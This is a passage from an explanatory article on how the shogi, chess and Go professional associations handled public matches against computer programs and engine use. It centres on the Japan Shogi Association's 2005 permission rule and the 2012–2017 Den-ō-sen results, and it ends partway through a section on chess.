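# How shogi, chess and Go associations governed matches against computers and the use of engines

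## The games, their associations and the programs that overtook the players

Shogi, chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of luck. Each has supported professional players for generations, and between 1997 and 2017 computer programs became stronger than the best human player in each game. An engine is a program that plays a board game and rates the moves available in a position, and it can now run on a phone. The associations that run professional and international play, and that can discipline participants, therefore had to make rules about machines that could beat their champions. Their rules differed, partly because the associations differ in who belongs to them, who pays for them and who judges accusations against players.

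Shogi and chess share an ancestor. In both, the players move pieces of different powers and win by trapping the opposing king. Unlike in chess, a shogi player who captures a piece keeps it "in hand" and may later put it back on the board as their own, so the pieces never run out and the number of possible moves stays high to the end. Go has one kind of piece, the stone. Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. By common estimates, chess has around 10⁴⁷ legal positions, shogi 10⁷¹ and Go 10¹⁷⁰. These figures help to explain why programs mastered chess first, but not why they mastered shogi and Go at almost the same time.

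### Ranks and ratings

Shogi and Go rank their players by dan, grades like those of judo black belts. Shogi apprentices climb from 6-kyū to 3-dan inside the Japan Shogi Association's school. The top two finishers in a half-yearly league of 3-dan players become professionals at 4-dan, and an apprentice who has not done so by the age of 26 normally has to leave. A professional can then rise as far as 9-dan by winning enough games or titles, and is never demoted. Go professionals start at 1-dan and can also rise as far as 9-dan. Few Go trainees turn professional either. The annual report of Japan's main Go association, the Nihon Ki-in's *2024年度事業報告*, lists about 60 trainees and seven new professionals for the year to March 2025.

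Chess uses a number instead. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, calculates ratings by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is approximately

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has 0.91. After the game FIDE adds K × (S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual result, E is the expected score and K is a constant, 10 for elite players. Someone who keeps scoring above expectation rises until their expected score matches their results. A dan grade records what a player once achieved, while a rating estimates how well that player performs now. Statistical tests for cheating need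 a baseline for what an honest player of a given strength would do, which is one reason they have gone furthest in chess. Shogi professionals have no official ratings, although fans calculate unofficial ones.

### Who runs each game

The Japan Shogi Association consists of the professionals it regulates. All regular professionals and some senior women's professionals are members, each with one vote at the general meeting, which votes on money, discipline and rules. The meeting elects the board every two years, and the directors choose a president from among themselves. Members receive a salary based on rank, plus fees for the games they play. Most of the fee money has historically come from newspapers and other media companies, which pay for the exclusive right to publish the games. The association lists negotiating these contracts first among its activities. Its most valuable product is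 the title match, a series of games between the holder of a major title and a qualified challenger.

The Nihon Ki-in has similar finances. According to a summary of its reform committee's work (日本棋院, 2025), its income in fiscal 2023 was 2.74 billion yen, of which about 60% (1.64 billion) came from tournaments. Its costs were 2.89 billion yen, half of which went on professionals. The share of income that it pays to players has risen from 29.1% to 52.5% as their number has grown. The association has tended to run a deficit for thirty years. Newspapers or newspaper groups sponsor all seven major Go titles. In March 2025 the chairman and all six executive directors were Nihon Ki-in professionals, though outsiders held nine of the seventeen seats on the full board.

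These associations depend on public interest in games between people, and fewer people in Japan now play. According to government surveys cited by the Nihon Ki-in, the number of Go players fell from 2.05 million in 2006 to 1.05 million in 2021. The number of shogi players fell from 4.42 million to 3.37 million over the same years. Engines cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the decline in Go had happened by 2011, well before any program beat a top professional on level terms. But an association with a deficit and a shrinking audience has reason to worry about anything that might make its champions look ordinary.

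Go has no world body with real disciplinary power over its professionals. The Nihon Ki-in, the Korea Baduk Association and the Chinese Weiqi Association (baduk and weiqi are the Korean and Chinese names for Go) each run their own professional system. Their representatives hold summit meetings, and the International Go Federation promotes the game worldwide, but a Korean rule on engines binds a Japanese professional only at Korean events.

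FIDE's members, by contrast, are national federations. Under the Charter of FIDE, there is one for each country or territory, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Individual players have no vote, and FIDE doesn't pay them salaries. They live on prizes, appearance fees, club contracts, teaching and, increasingly, online play. The Charter also divides discipline between two commissions. The Fair Play Commission, which is not elected, enforces the rules against cheating and has its own investigators. The elected Ethics and Disciplinary Commission hears the cases, with one chamber for first decisions and another for appeals. A player who loses there may be able to go on to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, a tribunal outside chess.

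This separation allows the investigators to appeal against the ethics commission's rulings. Chessdom reported that after the commission ruled against the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko, he appealed against the verdict, and the Fair Play Commission appealed because it was dissatisfied with some of the findings and with the penalty. The Fair Play Commission's appeal succeeded, while Shevchenko's was rejected. In July 2026, announcing a decision on complaints that its own Management Board had helped to bring against the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, FIDE (2026) described the ethics commission as independent of the president, the board and other elected bodies. That independence is limited, because the General Assembly elects the commission's members and can change its powers. The assembly held such an election in Budapest in September 2024, according to ChessBase's *Key decisions from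 the 2024 FIDE General Assembly*, and amended the commission's jurisdiction at the same meeting (FIDE, 2024).

There is a reasonable case for letting players judge players. Few outsiders can tell a suspicious move from a brilliant one, professionals know each other's habits, and a small guild can act within days. But the players who judge may have conflicts of interest. If a challenger comes under suspicion a week before a title match, the directors of the players' association have already sold that match to a newspaper. They may have lost games to the suspect, they draw on the same pool of fees, and if they remove the challenger, they must pick a replacement from among their colleagues. Even if all the directors are honest, their decision will look compromised. The Japan Shogi Association faced almost exactly this situation in 2016, when suspicion fell on Hiroyuki Miura. A separate tribunal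 removes much of the conflict, but it takes time and money that a body of fewer than two hundred active players may find hard to justify in a quiet year.

### How an engine rates a move

An engine rates a move by calculating what could follow from it. It generates the legal moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those replies, and searches deepest along the lines that look most promising. At the end of each line, an evaluation function, today usually a neural network trained on millions of positions, gives the position a score. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the continuation that scores best for it. If move A captures a piece but allows a reply that leads to a score of −3, while the best reply to the quiet move B still leaves +0.5, the engine ranks B first. Go engines search somewhat differently, but they also give the user a short list of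 candidate moves with a number beside each.

Chess, shogi and Go engines express their evaluations in different units. Chess engines measure an advantage in pawns, so +1.0 is worth roughly one pawn. Shogi engines use points, and a common formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−v/600)), converts a score v into a chance of winning, which makes 300 points about 62% and 1,000 points about 84%. Go engines usually estimate the chance of winning directly. Japanese television viewers have become used to such percentages. The specialist Go and shogi channel has shown one after every move since fiscal 2022, and its trade-magazine article, *勝てる！ 多チャンネル「囲碁・将棋チャンネル」編* (2024), reports that viewers who know little about the games like this feature.

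The winning percentages shown on screen are easy to misread. Minutes of the channel's programme council, 囲碁・将棋チャンネル's *番組審議会資料* (2026), record a complaint that a small lead near the end of a Go game appears as 1 against 99, which makes people stop watching. The figure is correct because it measures the chance of winning, not the margin, and even half a point is decisive when nothing is left to fight over. In the middle of a game, the percentage can overstate a player's chances because it assumes accurate play from then on, and the only winning line may be one that no human would find. Wataru Kamimura, a shogi professional, writes in *The Circumstances of Side Pawn Capture* that the game has become "more severe" now that AI evaluations quantify every position. His favourite opening for the second player, once common in title matches, gets a poor score.

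Secret help is hard to prevent because an engine's output is so short. A player can read a recommended move in a second, and an accomplice can signal it with two coordinates. A professional who already understands the position needs no explanation. Often the player would need only the score. A sudden jump in it means that a strong move exists, and a player who knows this will spend half an hour looking for it instead of playing something routine. A handful of such moments commonly decide a close game, so one or two glances may be enough.

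A device does not have to be powerful to run a strong engine. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ points out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. A phone can also show the analysis of a much faster computer at home. A friend watching a live broadcast that shows engine scores has most of what is needed to help a player, even without owning an engine.

### When the programs passed the players

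Most accounts date computers overtaking the best chess players to May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. That date is, if anything, too early, because Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer and won by only one point. By the end of 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, there was little doubt that programs were stronger.

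Shogi programs took longer to overtake the best players. In 1996 Yoshiharu Habu, the dominant player of the period, predicted that a computer would beat him in 2015. *Shogi Information*, an undated page that Kayama and Yamada wrote by early 2010, perhaps some years earlier, still placed the strongest human 700 or 800 rating points above the strongest program. Programs won a five-game team match against active professionals in 2013, and in 2017 the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō, who held Meijin, the game's oldest title.

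In Go, programs overtook the top players abruptly. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. The defeats seem to have left little resentment. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, visited the Nihon Ki-in in November 2024 for a commemorative game with Yūta Iyama, and according to the association's annual report, the reception afterwards led to contacts with new sponsors.

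The gap in 2026 can only be estimated, since top players no longer meet engines in serious matches on level terms. Rating lists for chess engines put the best of them at around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The lists mainly compare programs with one another, so the two scales do not line up exactly, but a deficit of 700 points would mean an expected score below 2%, or about one draw in thirty games. That deficit is close to the lead that Kayama and Yamada once gave humans in shogi. Go players measure the gap by the number of extra stones the weaker player starts with, and leading professionals need two or three against the strongest engines. Shogi has no official ratings, and there is no agreed figure for the gap.

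### Two decisions

Every association had to decide whether to let its members play programs in public. A defeat could damage the reputation that newspapers were paying for, but a match could attract a new sponsor and a large audience. In 2005, the Japan Shogi Association barred professionals from playing programs in public without its consent.

Associations also had to decide whether players might use engines. They had little means of stopping their use in private study, but all of them now forbid it during over-the-board (face-to-face) games. *FPL Regulations 2024* (FIDE, 2024) defines cheating to include the deliberate use of electronic devices or any other source of information or advice, so a friend's signal counts as well as a phone. Covert assistance, the secret use of an engine or of a person relaying its moves, is an offence only because a rule forbids it. The International Correspondence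 Chess Federation, whose players have days to consider each move, allows engines.

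## The case for controlling public matches against programs

The Japan Shogi Association introduced its permission rule in October 2005, before any program had beaten a shogi professional in a public game without a handicap. The directors acted after results that summer startled people who followed the game.

### The summer of 2005

Gekisashi, a program by Yoshimasa Tsuruoka, won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2005. The Yomiuri newspaper then invited it to play against regional representatives in a national amateur tournament on 25 and 26 June. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)* (Takizawa, 2019) reports that the program won both its preliminary games and one knockout game before losing, reaching the last 16 in a field of 56. In exhibition games afterwards, it beat one former champion and lost to another. Akira Watanabe, who held Ryūō, one of the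 two most prestigious professional titles, rated it at least an amateur 6-dan.

On 24 July the association itself staged two games in which professionals gave Gekisashi a bishop handicap, starting without one of their two strongest attacking pieces. Watanabe won, but Kazuki Kimura, a title challenger, lost. A bishop had been the customary handicap between a top professional and a top amateur, and according to Takizawa the amateurs won only about a third of those games. Kimura's lecture *人工知能について思うこと* (2018) describes how professionals saw the programs at the time. He was bitterly disappointed but expected to win a rematch, because programs still made laughably bad moves in the opening and middle game. They were already excellent in the endgame, so a professional had to build a lead early.

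On 18 September 2005, in Komatsu, the 5-dan professional Takanori Hashimoto played the program TACOS without a handicap. JAIST (2005), the research institute where TACOS was developed, described this as the first such game played in public. TACOS gained an advantage in the opening and kept it until about the 80th move, by which time much of the audience expected it to win. Hashimoto then defended superbly, the program began to make odd moves, and he won. Jun Nagashima, one of the program's developers, wrote in his official research report for 2005 that he had spent the year improving its opening play, the known weakness of shogi programs, and that the work had paid off in this game.

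### What the rule covered

About four weeks later, the association told its professionals not to play programs in public without its permission. The Japan Times reported that it would handle any match offers discreetly. Amateurs could still play programs anywhere, and professionals could still practise against them in private. The association also maintained relations with programmers. Just over a week after the announcement, it hosted a contest in Tokyo between the eight leading programs, and its directors and players continued to appear as commentators at the annual computer championship.

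Kimura and the journalist 増田 (2010) describe the rule as a ban on *unauthorised* games, which is more exact than the common description of it as a total ban. A contributor to the forum thread *Recent computer progress in Shogi* (2010) quoted an encyclopedia entry saying that the association "banned professional shogi players from competing against a computer". Takizawa, who was president of the Computer Shogi Association, also writes that it prohibited public games, although he describes two that took place while the rule was in force. The distinction matters because an association that can license a match can also choose its date, opponent and price. For most members, though, the rule amounted to a total ban. The known exceptions up to January 2012 are four games in just over six years, all played by current or former title holders.

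It is less clear whether the rule included a fixed price. *Shōgi showdown for supercomputer* (Otake, 2011) reported that the association's president, Kunio Yonenaga, had forbidden public games unless the organisers paid at least 100 million yen for each one. The Japan Times mentioned no figure in 2005, and the association later approved a match without a sponsor. The 100 million yen looks more like Yonenaga's asking price than a condition he always enforced.

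### Reputation and market value

The officials gave two reasons in 2005. Kazuyoshi Nishimura, a director, feared that a single defeat could create the impression that professionals "are weaker than the software". Yonenaga, a former Meijin who had become president that May, was concerned about money. He said that a match against a computer "has a market value of its own" and that he wanted to be cautious about accepting easy offers. He had overseen the making of a shogi program for beginners, so he was not hostile to computers.

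Yonenaga was franker in an interview for the January 2011 issue of the monthly *Chūō Kōron*, which Otake quotes. He said that a professional's win against a computer is not news, but a defeat "turns into a big deal". On this view, a professional who accepted a casual invitation had little to gain from winning and a great deal to lose. Kimura remembers the same two motives. If events were held haphazardly, a professional was bound to lose sooner or later, and press coverage could then damage trust in the whole profession. Yonenaga also wanted any such games to be large, sponsored events.

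The two reasons support somewhat different policies, since an association concerned only with its reputation would have refused every match instead of selling as many as the market would take. But both are reasons to keep matches rare. A sponsor will pay much more for a game that might be a professional's first loss to a program than for the tenth such game. If Hashimoto had lost in Komatsu, the association would have given away its most saleable event at a regional tournament.

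### A loss shared by 150 players

The best argument for the rule is based on the difference between what the player and everyone else stand to lose from a match. It doesn't assume that professionals are vain or secretive.

In an invented example, a company offers a professional 1 million yen to play a public game against a program. Allowing for the chance that he loses, the game will cost the association's 150 active players 15 million yen through weaker newspaper contracts and fewer paid engagements, or 100,000 yen each if they share the loss equally. The player who accepts still gains 900,000 yen, although the group as a whole loses 14 million yen.

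In general terms, let F be the player's fee, p the chance of defeat, D the total cost of a defeat and n the number of members who share it. Accepting pays for the player whenever

F > pD / n,

but it pays for the members as a whole only when

F > pD.

In the example, any fee between 100,000 and 15 million yen will tempt the player to accept a match that harms the group. A player who turns the money down has no assurance that the next one will do the same, so good intentions don't solve the problem. A struggling 4-dan is also much more likely than a champion with a large income to accept 1 million yen, and much more likely to lose. Newspapers will still report that a professional lost to a computer.

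A permission rule gives the decision to a body that has to consider the full expected loss to the members, pD, which is the probability of defeat multiplied by the damage it would do. A high minimum fee has much the same effect. At even odds, a fee of 100 million yen would cover the expected loss from a defeat that cost the members up to 200 million, provided that enough of the money went to the association and not just to the player.

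Central control can also improve the terms of a match. Hitoshi Matsubara, in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, recalls that Kasparov received no information about Deep Blue before their match, whereas IBM's team had all his games. An association that can withhold all its players is much better placed to demand practice time with the program or a sensible time limit than a young professional invited to a local festival.

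This argument depends on D being large, and in 2005 the directors could only guess its size. They had seen no professional lose on level terms, so they could not know how sponsors would react. An exciting match could even benefit colleagues who did not play, by attracting new followers to shogi. If so, individuals would accept too *few* matches, and the association would still have had a reason to coordinate them, but it should have been encouraging its members to play.

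### Secrecy, measurement and delay

Critics could object that the rule hid something the public was entitled to know. Newspapers and their readers were paying to follow the best shogi in Japan. If a program could beat some of the professionals, the association was protecting its income by keeping the proof from them.

Defenders of the policy can answer that it hid very little. Takizawa lists 35 games between programs and strong amateurs from 2006 to 2010, of which the programs won 21. Professionals commented publicly and candidly on some of these games. In 2008 Kiyokazu Katsumata, a 6-dan, rated the leading programs as equal to the semifinalists in a national amateur tournament. Amateurs of that standard sometimes win games in professional events. Anyone who followed computer shogi could work out that programs were catching up with professionals. A casual newspaper reader probably could not,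 and the directors were worried about what such readers thought of professionals.

Researchers had a narrower complaint. Takizawa believes that programs had reached the strength of an average professional by 2010 but not that of the best, and he regrets that they did not play many more games against top players during those years. He has a point, because a few games give only a rough estimate of a program's strength. If a program and a professional are evenly matched and draws are ignored, the program's score over n games has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. That is 35 percentage points for two games, roughly the number that the association allowed on level terms in the period, and 5 points for a hundred. Estimating the program's expected score to within ten points either way would take about a hundred games.

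The association could fairly reply that it had no duty to supply test subjects. Professionals earn their living from games, and Matsubara, Nakashima and colleagues accepted in *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状* (2010) that a high-profile game costs money. Games against amateurs also gave a rough measure of a program's strength. But they could not show how programs compared with professionals, which was the more interesting question, so research did lose something.

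The rule only postponed defeat, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds. Kimura's account suggests that Yonenaga expected a defeat eventually. Each year of delay let the association negotiate newspaper contracts with its reputation intact and gave Yonenaga time to find sponsors.

But delay had a drawback, because a match is most valuable while its outcome is uncertain. Hideyuki Nakashima, who negotiated with Yonenaga for the Information Processing Society of Japan, worried in 2010 that the programs would soon be too strong for a worthwhile contest. The association was less worried, and by Nakashima's account it expected to put forward the Meijin in about five years. The Meijin eventually played in 2017, when the programs were well ahead. Some members may have been more eager for matches than their leaders. After two programs beat the country's leading amateurs in May 2008, the young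 professional Yasuaki Murayama, who was commentating, said it was now the professionals' turn to play.

### Four permitted games

The association gave its first permission within days of announcing the rule. On 23 October 2005, at the International Shogi Forum, Toshiyuki Moriuchi, then Meijin, played YSS, the winner of the contest the association was hosting that weekend. He gave a bishop handicap, both sides had 30 seconds a move, and he won. There is no known fee for the game. It carried little risk, since people would easily have excused a champion who lost a fast game without his bishop.

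Watanabe took a much greater risk on 21 March 2007, when he played Bonanza without a handicap at a Tokyo hotel. Kunihito Hoki, a chemist who knew little about shogi, had written the program, and it had won the world computer championship at its first attempt. Each side had two hours, then one minute a move. Daiwa Securities sponsored the match to promote a new professional tournament it was launching. If Yonenaga held to his minimum, Daiwa paid at least 100 million yen, but no confirmed figure is known.

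Watanabe won in 112 moves. The game was close until Bonanza erred near the end. Kimura recalls that Watanabe looked tense. Watanabe knew he needed a lead before the endgame, and he knew what the newspapers would print if he lost. Kimura thought this pressure could make a player too timid to attack when he should.

The match is the best evidence for Yonenaga's claim about market value. Hoki's slides on Bonanza, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, list a colour report on a newspaper front page, national television news, an hour-long documentary on the public broadcaster NHK and a paperback book. The association gained a new tournament sponsor and kept its reputation. But Watanabe came close to losing, and a defeat would have brought at least as much publicity.

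The next match took almost three years to arrange, mainly because money was short. In 2007 Matsubara, Nakashima and a colleague from the Information Processing Society thought of holding it to mark the society's fiftieth anniversary in 2010. Yonenaga agreed in principle. They planned to play a women's professional early in 2009 and, if the computer won, a male professional that autumn and one of the very best players in 2010. Then a large company that had seemed likely to sponsor the match withdrew, and after the financial crash of 2008 the organisers could not find another sponsor. In December 2009 Yonenaga and Nakashima agreed to go ahead in the autumn of 2010 with or without one.

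This decision is hard to reconcile with a strict minimum of 100 million yen. The association may have valued the publicity, or it may have judged that it risked less with the player it chose, Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading women's professional. Women's professionals have a separate league, which they can enter without meeting the association's standard for a regular 4-dan. In April 2010 the society delivered a formal written challenge. In his reply, Yonenaga congratulated the society on its nerve and assigned Komazakura, the women players' fan club, to run the match.

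Shimizu played Akara 2010 on 11 October 2010 at the University of Tokyo. Each side had three hours, then one minute a move. Akara chose its moves by a vote among four programs running on more than a hundred computers, with three points for Gekisashi's vote and two for each of the others. Matsubara's team had explained the system to Shimizu and given her all four programs to practise against. Takeshi Itō (2010), in *編集にあたって*, had argued for such care over the conditions because Kasparov's complaints had left doubts about the fairness of the Deep Blue match.

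Akara won in 86 moves, after Shimizu ran short of time and made a mistake. More than 750 spectators attended, many more than the association had expected, as did over 70 media organisations. Matsubara's account also supports Yonenaga's view of the stakes. Matsubara and Nakashima had promised to shave their heads if the computer lost, and Matsubara admits that his side had little to lose and the professionals a great deal.

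Yonenaga, who was 68 and had retired as a player in 2003, nominated himself for the next match. On 14 January 2012, at the association's headquarters in Tokyo, he played Bonkras, a program by the Fujitsu researcher Eiki Ito that had won the 2011 computer championship. The time limits were the same as in Shimizu's match. The internet company Dwango co-organised the match and showed it live on its video service. The fee is not known. As president, Yonenaga decided which matches to permit, so choosing himself was awkward, but his defeat would do less harm to the profession than an active champion's.

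Yonenaga prepared as hard as any active player, according to Kimura, and spent many hours looking for the program's habits. He opened with a strange king move, meant to take Bonkras away from the positions in its stored games. Kimura thinks Yonenaga then hoped to block the board with short-range pieces, because some programs of the time moved aimlessly when they could not find a way through. Bonkras broke through, and Fujitsu (2012) announced its win in 113 moves.

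People disagreed about which defeat was the first of a professional by a program. Matsubara regarded it as Akara's win. But a year later, Otake wrote that shogi's professionals had avoided the embarrassment suffered in chess. Asiajin's *The First Top Pro vs Computer Shogi (Japanese Chess) Match Was Won* (2012) credited Bonkras, but noted that its opponent, Yonenaga, had retired. The association had put forward a women's champion and then a retired player, so programs had won two public matches before any active regular professional had lost one on level terms. Even Kimura could not tell from Yonenaga's game how strong the programs had become, because Yonenaga was long retired and had played so oddly. Kimura and his colleagues found out from the team match of 2013, the second event in what became the Den-ō-sen series.

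## The case for playing the programs in public

Immediately after losing to Bonkras in January 2012, Kunio Yonenaga announced the next contest, in which the Japan Shogi Association would pick five professionals to play the five leading programs from that year's computer championship. He had also proposed the 2012 match, after watching Bonkras win the 2011 title, according to the 2020 instalment of Takizawa's history of the championship. Yonenaga, the association's president, had earlier restricted public matches but was now their main promoter. He died in December 2012, before the team match began.

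The permission rule had never ruled out licensed matches, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. The association consented to every game in the Den-ō-sen (roughly "electric king match") series. Programmers, a sponsor and some professionals each had reasons to want the matches.

### Who wanted the matches

Programmers wanted to know how strong their programs were, and opinions differed widely. After the 2013 match, Kimura thought programs and professionals were about level. In 2014 he heard Hiroyuki Iida, a professional who had retired early to work on artificial intelligence, say that a program could beat current professionals even after giving up its rook. Kimura wondered what Iida was talking about. Only games between programs and professionals could settle the disagreement. The programmers also wanted publicity for their field. Matsubara judged that Akara's win in 2010 had given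 the Information Processing Society the attention it wanted, although the society had not yet achieved its main aim of beating a top professional.

The sponsor was Dwango, which had co-organised Yonenaga's match. A paper on shogi and new media, *IT 進展による新しいメディアと、将棋とファンとの関係性の変遷*, quotes its press office as saying shogi was an effective way to reach older users. Two business journalists cited in the paper add that Dwango wanted more paying members and hoped the game's long tradition would attract large companies willing to pay high prices for advertising. In one of Dwango's broadcasts, two leading professionals played on a giant board in a baseball stadium with cars as the pieces, and one side's were classic Toyotas.

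Kimura said some professionals would play any opponent, but he was among those who hoped not to be chosen. Professionals already had a full schedule of tournament games, and Yonenaga's example had shown how much extra work it took to prepare for a program. For 2013, the association collected nominations, and players could nominate themselves.

For the profession as a whole, the argument for playing was that defeat was coming anyway. Kimura says he first realised in 2007 that a professional might lose. If the association had refused all further matches, fans with a strong program at home could still have checked professionals' published games for mistakes. The public would have learned that programs were stronger, and the association would have earned nothing from it. By agreeing to play, the association could influence the time limits, the hardware and the choice of referee.

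### The results from 2013 to 2017

Takizawa lists every game in the main series, with the thinking time for each side. A player who used up that time had one minute per move.

| Year | Professionals' wins | Programs' wins | Draws | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 hours |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 hours |
| 2014 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 2015 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 hours |
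| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 hours |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 1 | |

The professionals won the first game of the 2013 match, in which 18-year-old Kōru Abe beat the program Shūeso. A week later, on 30 March, Shin'ichi Satō, a 4-dan, lost to Ponanza and became the first active regular professional to lose a public game to a program on level terms. In the last game GPS Shogi, running on nearly 700 computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the ten or so players in the top league.

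Hardware had been contentious since 2010, when many people told Matsubara's team that it was unfair to use more than a hundred computers against one woman. Matsubara replied that professionals were so good that the programmers needed all the computing power they could get. From 2014 the organisers limited each program to one personal computer. The professionals still lost that year's match 4–1, but won 3–2 in 2015.

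In 2016 the organisers replaced the team match with two games between the professional who won a new tournament, the Eiō, and the program that won a separate computer tournament. Ponanza beat Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 in 2016 and Amahiko Satō, who was also Meijin, 2–0 in 2017.

In October 2016 The Japan Times reported that professionals had won five games against programs since 2012, lost twelve and drawn one. Takizawa's list gives the same figures for that date if Yonenaga's defeat is included. Professionals lost both games in 2017, which brought the score to five wins, fourteen losses and a draw. These counts exclude rematches outside the main series, such as Kōhei Funae's win over Tsutsukana on the last day of 2013 and Tatsuya Sugai's second loss to Shūeso in July 2014, after almost twenty hours.

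The overall score is a poor measure of strength because it combines different programs, computers and time limits. Ponanza's record is more informative, since it played in all five years from 2013 and won all seven of its games. A program evenly matched with its opponents would have a (1/2)⁷ chance of doing that, or less than 1%. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Ponanza is singled out here for having the best record, and its developer kept improving it. But Kimura, who was reluctant at the time to accept that Ponanza had passed the professionals, later concluded that it might well have done so early in the series.

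### The terms of the 2016 match

The 2016 match required agreement on many conditions, as ドワンゴ・日本将棋連盟's *第1期 電王戦 対局ルール* shows. Dwango and the association had also jointly organised the tournament that selected Ponanza, according to ドワンゴ・日本将棋連盟's *第3回 将棋電王トーナメント ルール* (2015). The association therefore co-organised a match in which one of its own members played. There is no known figure for the players' fees.

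Each side had eight hours, unusually long for the series, spread over two days. Kimura says that the organisers had earlier settled on five hours because three was rather short for a person and six was tiring. Adding a second day solved the problem of tiredness, but it meant that the program could have calculated all night. The professional therefore wrote down his first move after 6 p.m. and sealed it in an envelope, and the program had to stop calculating until the next morning. Its developer had to let the referee and organisers check that it had stopped. The professional could still think about the position overnight, and the program could continue to calculate during meal breaks.

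Ponanza had to run on the same standard hardware as in the qualifying tournament, and its developer could change the software only during a fixed period after that tournament. Once a game had started, nobody could operate the computer without the referee's supervision, except to enter moves or to stop and restart it for the sealed move. If the program caused a fault, the time spent on repairs was deducted from its thinking time. The clock stopped for other faults.

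A robot arm moved the pieces, with a person standing by in case it failed. Neither side lost time if the arm was slow, because the program's clock stopped as soon as its move appeared on the screen, and the professional's clock started only after the arm had moved the piece and an official had read out the move.

The referee was one of the association's professionals, which appeared to give the human side an advantage. He controlled the whole game, including disputes over faults and mistakes, and if it was still going after 256 moves, he could declare a result that neither side could challenge. The developer had some protection, because he could resign on the program's behalf and would join the professional and the organisers in settling any question that the rules did not cover.

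The most detailed safeguards dealt with cheating by the computer's side. The developer had to keep a record of the program's moves and thinking times. Anyone who suspected cheating could report it to the organisers with their reasons. The organisers would then set up a committee, pay for the investigation and publish its findings, and the committee could change the result. There was no equivalent procedure for suspicions against the professional. Less than five months after the second game, the association had to deal with a suspicion against Miura without such a procedure.

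### Practising against a frozen program

The most heated dispute was about lending programs to the professionals before they played. The practice began with Ichiyo Shimizu's match as a matter of fairness, because Matsubara's team had studied her published games and chosen an opening to suit Akara. Yonenaga received a computer with Bonkras installed. He played his strange king move because Bonanza's author had told him that programs of that family responded oddly to it.

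The organisers went further for the 2015 match, requiring developers to hand over their programs several months in advance and not alter them afterwards, according to slides from 人工知能学会, Japan's society for artificial intelligence research. The slides describe the match as in effect a handicap match in the professionals' favour.

A frozen program is an unusual opponent because it cannot learn from its practice games. A professional who finds a mistake can look for a sequence of moves that leads to it, check that the program repeats the mistake, and save the sequence for the match. Suppose that he would win a share p of ordinary games, but can reach a winning trap with probability r. His expected score, ignoring draws, is

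r + (1 − r)p.

If p is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the expected score is 0.55. A player who would normally lose nine games in ten becomes a slight favourite, although the program plays every other position as well as before.

This is roughly what happened in the fifth game of 2015. The teams were level at 2–2 when Chikara Akutsu, an 8-dan, faced AWAKE. In practice games, he had found that he could get the program to place a bishop deep in his territory, where he could surround and capture the piece. AWAKE made this move in the match, and its developer, Ryōichi Kose, resigned after only 21 moves. Kose, a former apprentice at the association's school, was unhappy that a professional had used a trap that was already public. An amateur had beaten AWAKE with it a few weeks earlier at a promotional event.

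Akutsu had broken no rule, and professionals always look for weaknesses in their opponents' play. With the team result at stake, he had good reason to take his best chance. But a human opponent who lost to a trap in February would have avoided it in April, and the organisers had forbidden Kose to modify AWAKE so that it could avoid the trap too. The game showed that Akutsu had prepared well, but viewers learned very little from it about whether a professional could outplay a program.

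Takuya Nagase's win that year was also unusual. He declined to promote a bishop, a legal choice that players hardly ever make, and the program Selene failed to recognise the move and replied illegally. Without these two games, the professionals would have lost 2–1 instead of winning 3–2. The slides describe the professionals as having only "more or less" won the match.

Still, professionals usually lost even when they were lent the programs beforehand. Yonenaga lost despite his preparation, and in 2014 the professionals practised against frozen programs and lost 4–1. Before the 2017 match, according to the language-teaching site JapanesePod101, Amahiko Satō borrowed Ponanza, played more than 150 practice games and won hardly any. If that is right, his private games measured the program's strength much better than the two public ones. But an association or a developer can keep private results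 quiet, and outsiders cannot check the conditions. Because the two match games were played in front of an audience, their result was hard to deny.

The 2016 arrangement was probably the fairest of those tried, because the developer had some time to improve the program after the qualifying tournament. Professionals need access to a program to prepare properly, but its developer can provide that without leaving known faults in place for months.

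### Why the series ended

The series most likely ended in 2017 because nobody doubted the result any more. Kimura said in January 2018 that no professional was likely to want to challenge the programs again. The Meijin had also already played and lost, in the best-known version of the contest. A third match would have needed a handicap or a much weaker computer to be interesting.

The Information Processing Society had reached a similar view two years earlier. In November 2015 Matsubara announced the end of its project to beat a top professional, by which he meant someone who had held several major titles for some years. No such player had faced a program since the project began. The society relied instead on an analysis indicating that programs had caught up with the best players, meaning they would probably win most games in a long series. Matsubara regretted that the match had never happened,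 but he was pleased that professionals now used programs to study and sometimes adopted their new moves.

Dwango also supported the Eiō, which began as a way to choose the professionals' representative and, according to 古作 in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, became a full title in its third term, in fiscal 2017. Dwango had come to shogi to sponsor matches against computers, and this gave it a reason to keep paying for games between people. Kimura thought Yonenaga's plan had worked for the association and its members, although he had not imagined that professionals would stop winning so soon.

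### Chess matches outside the federation's control

FIDE had much less to do with the major chess matches against computers. Garry Kasparov did not need its consent to play Deep Blue in 1997, because he had broken with the federation in 1993 and held a rival world title, while Anatoly Karpov was FIDE's champion. IBM staged the match, negotiated the terms with Kasparov and paid the prize money of $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser.

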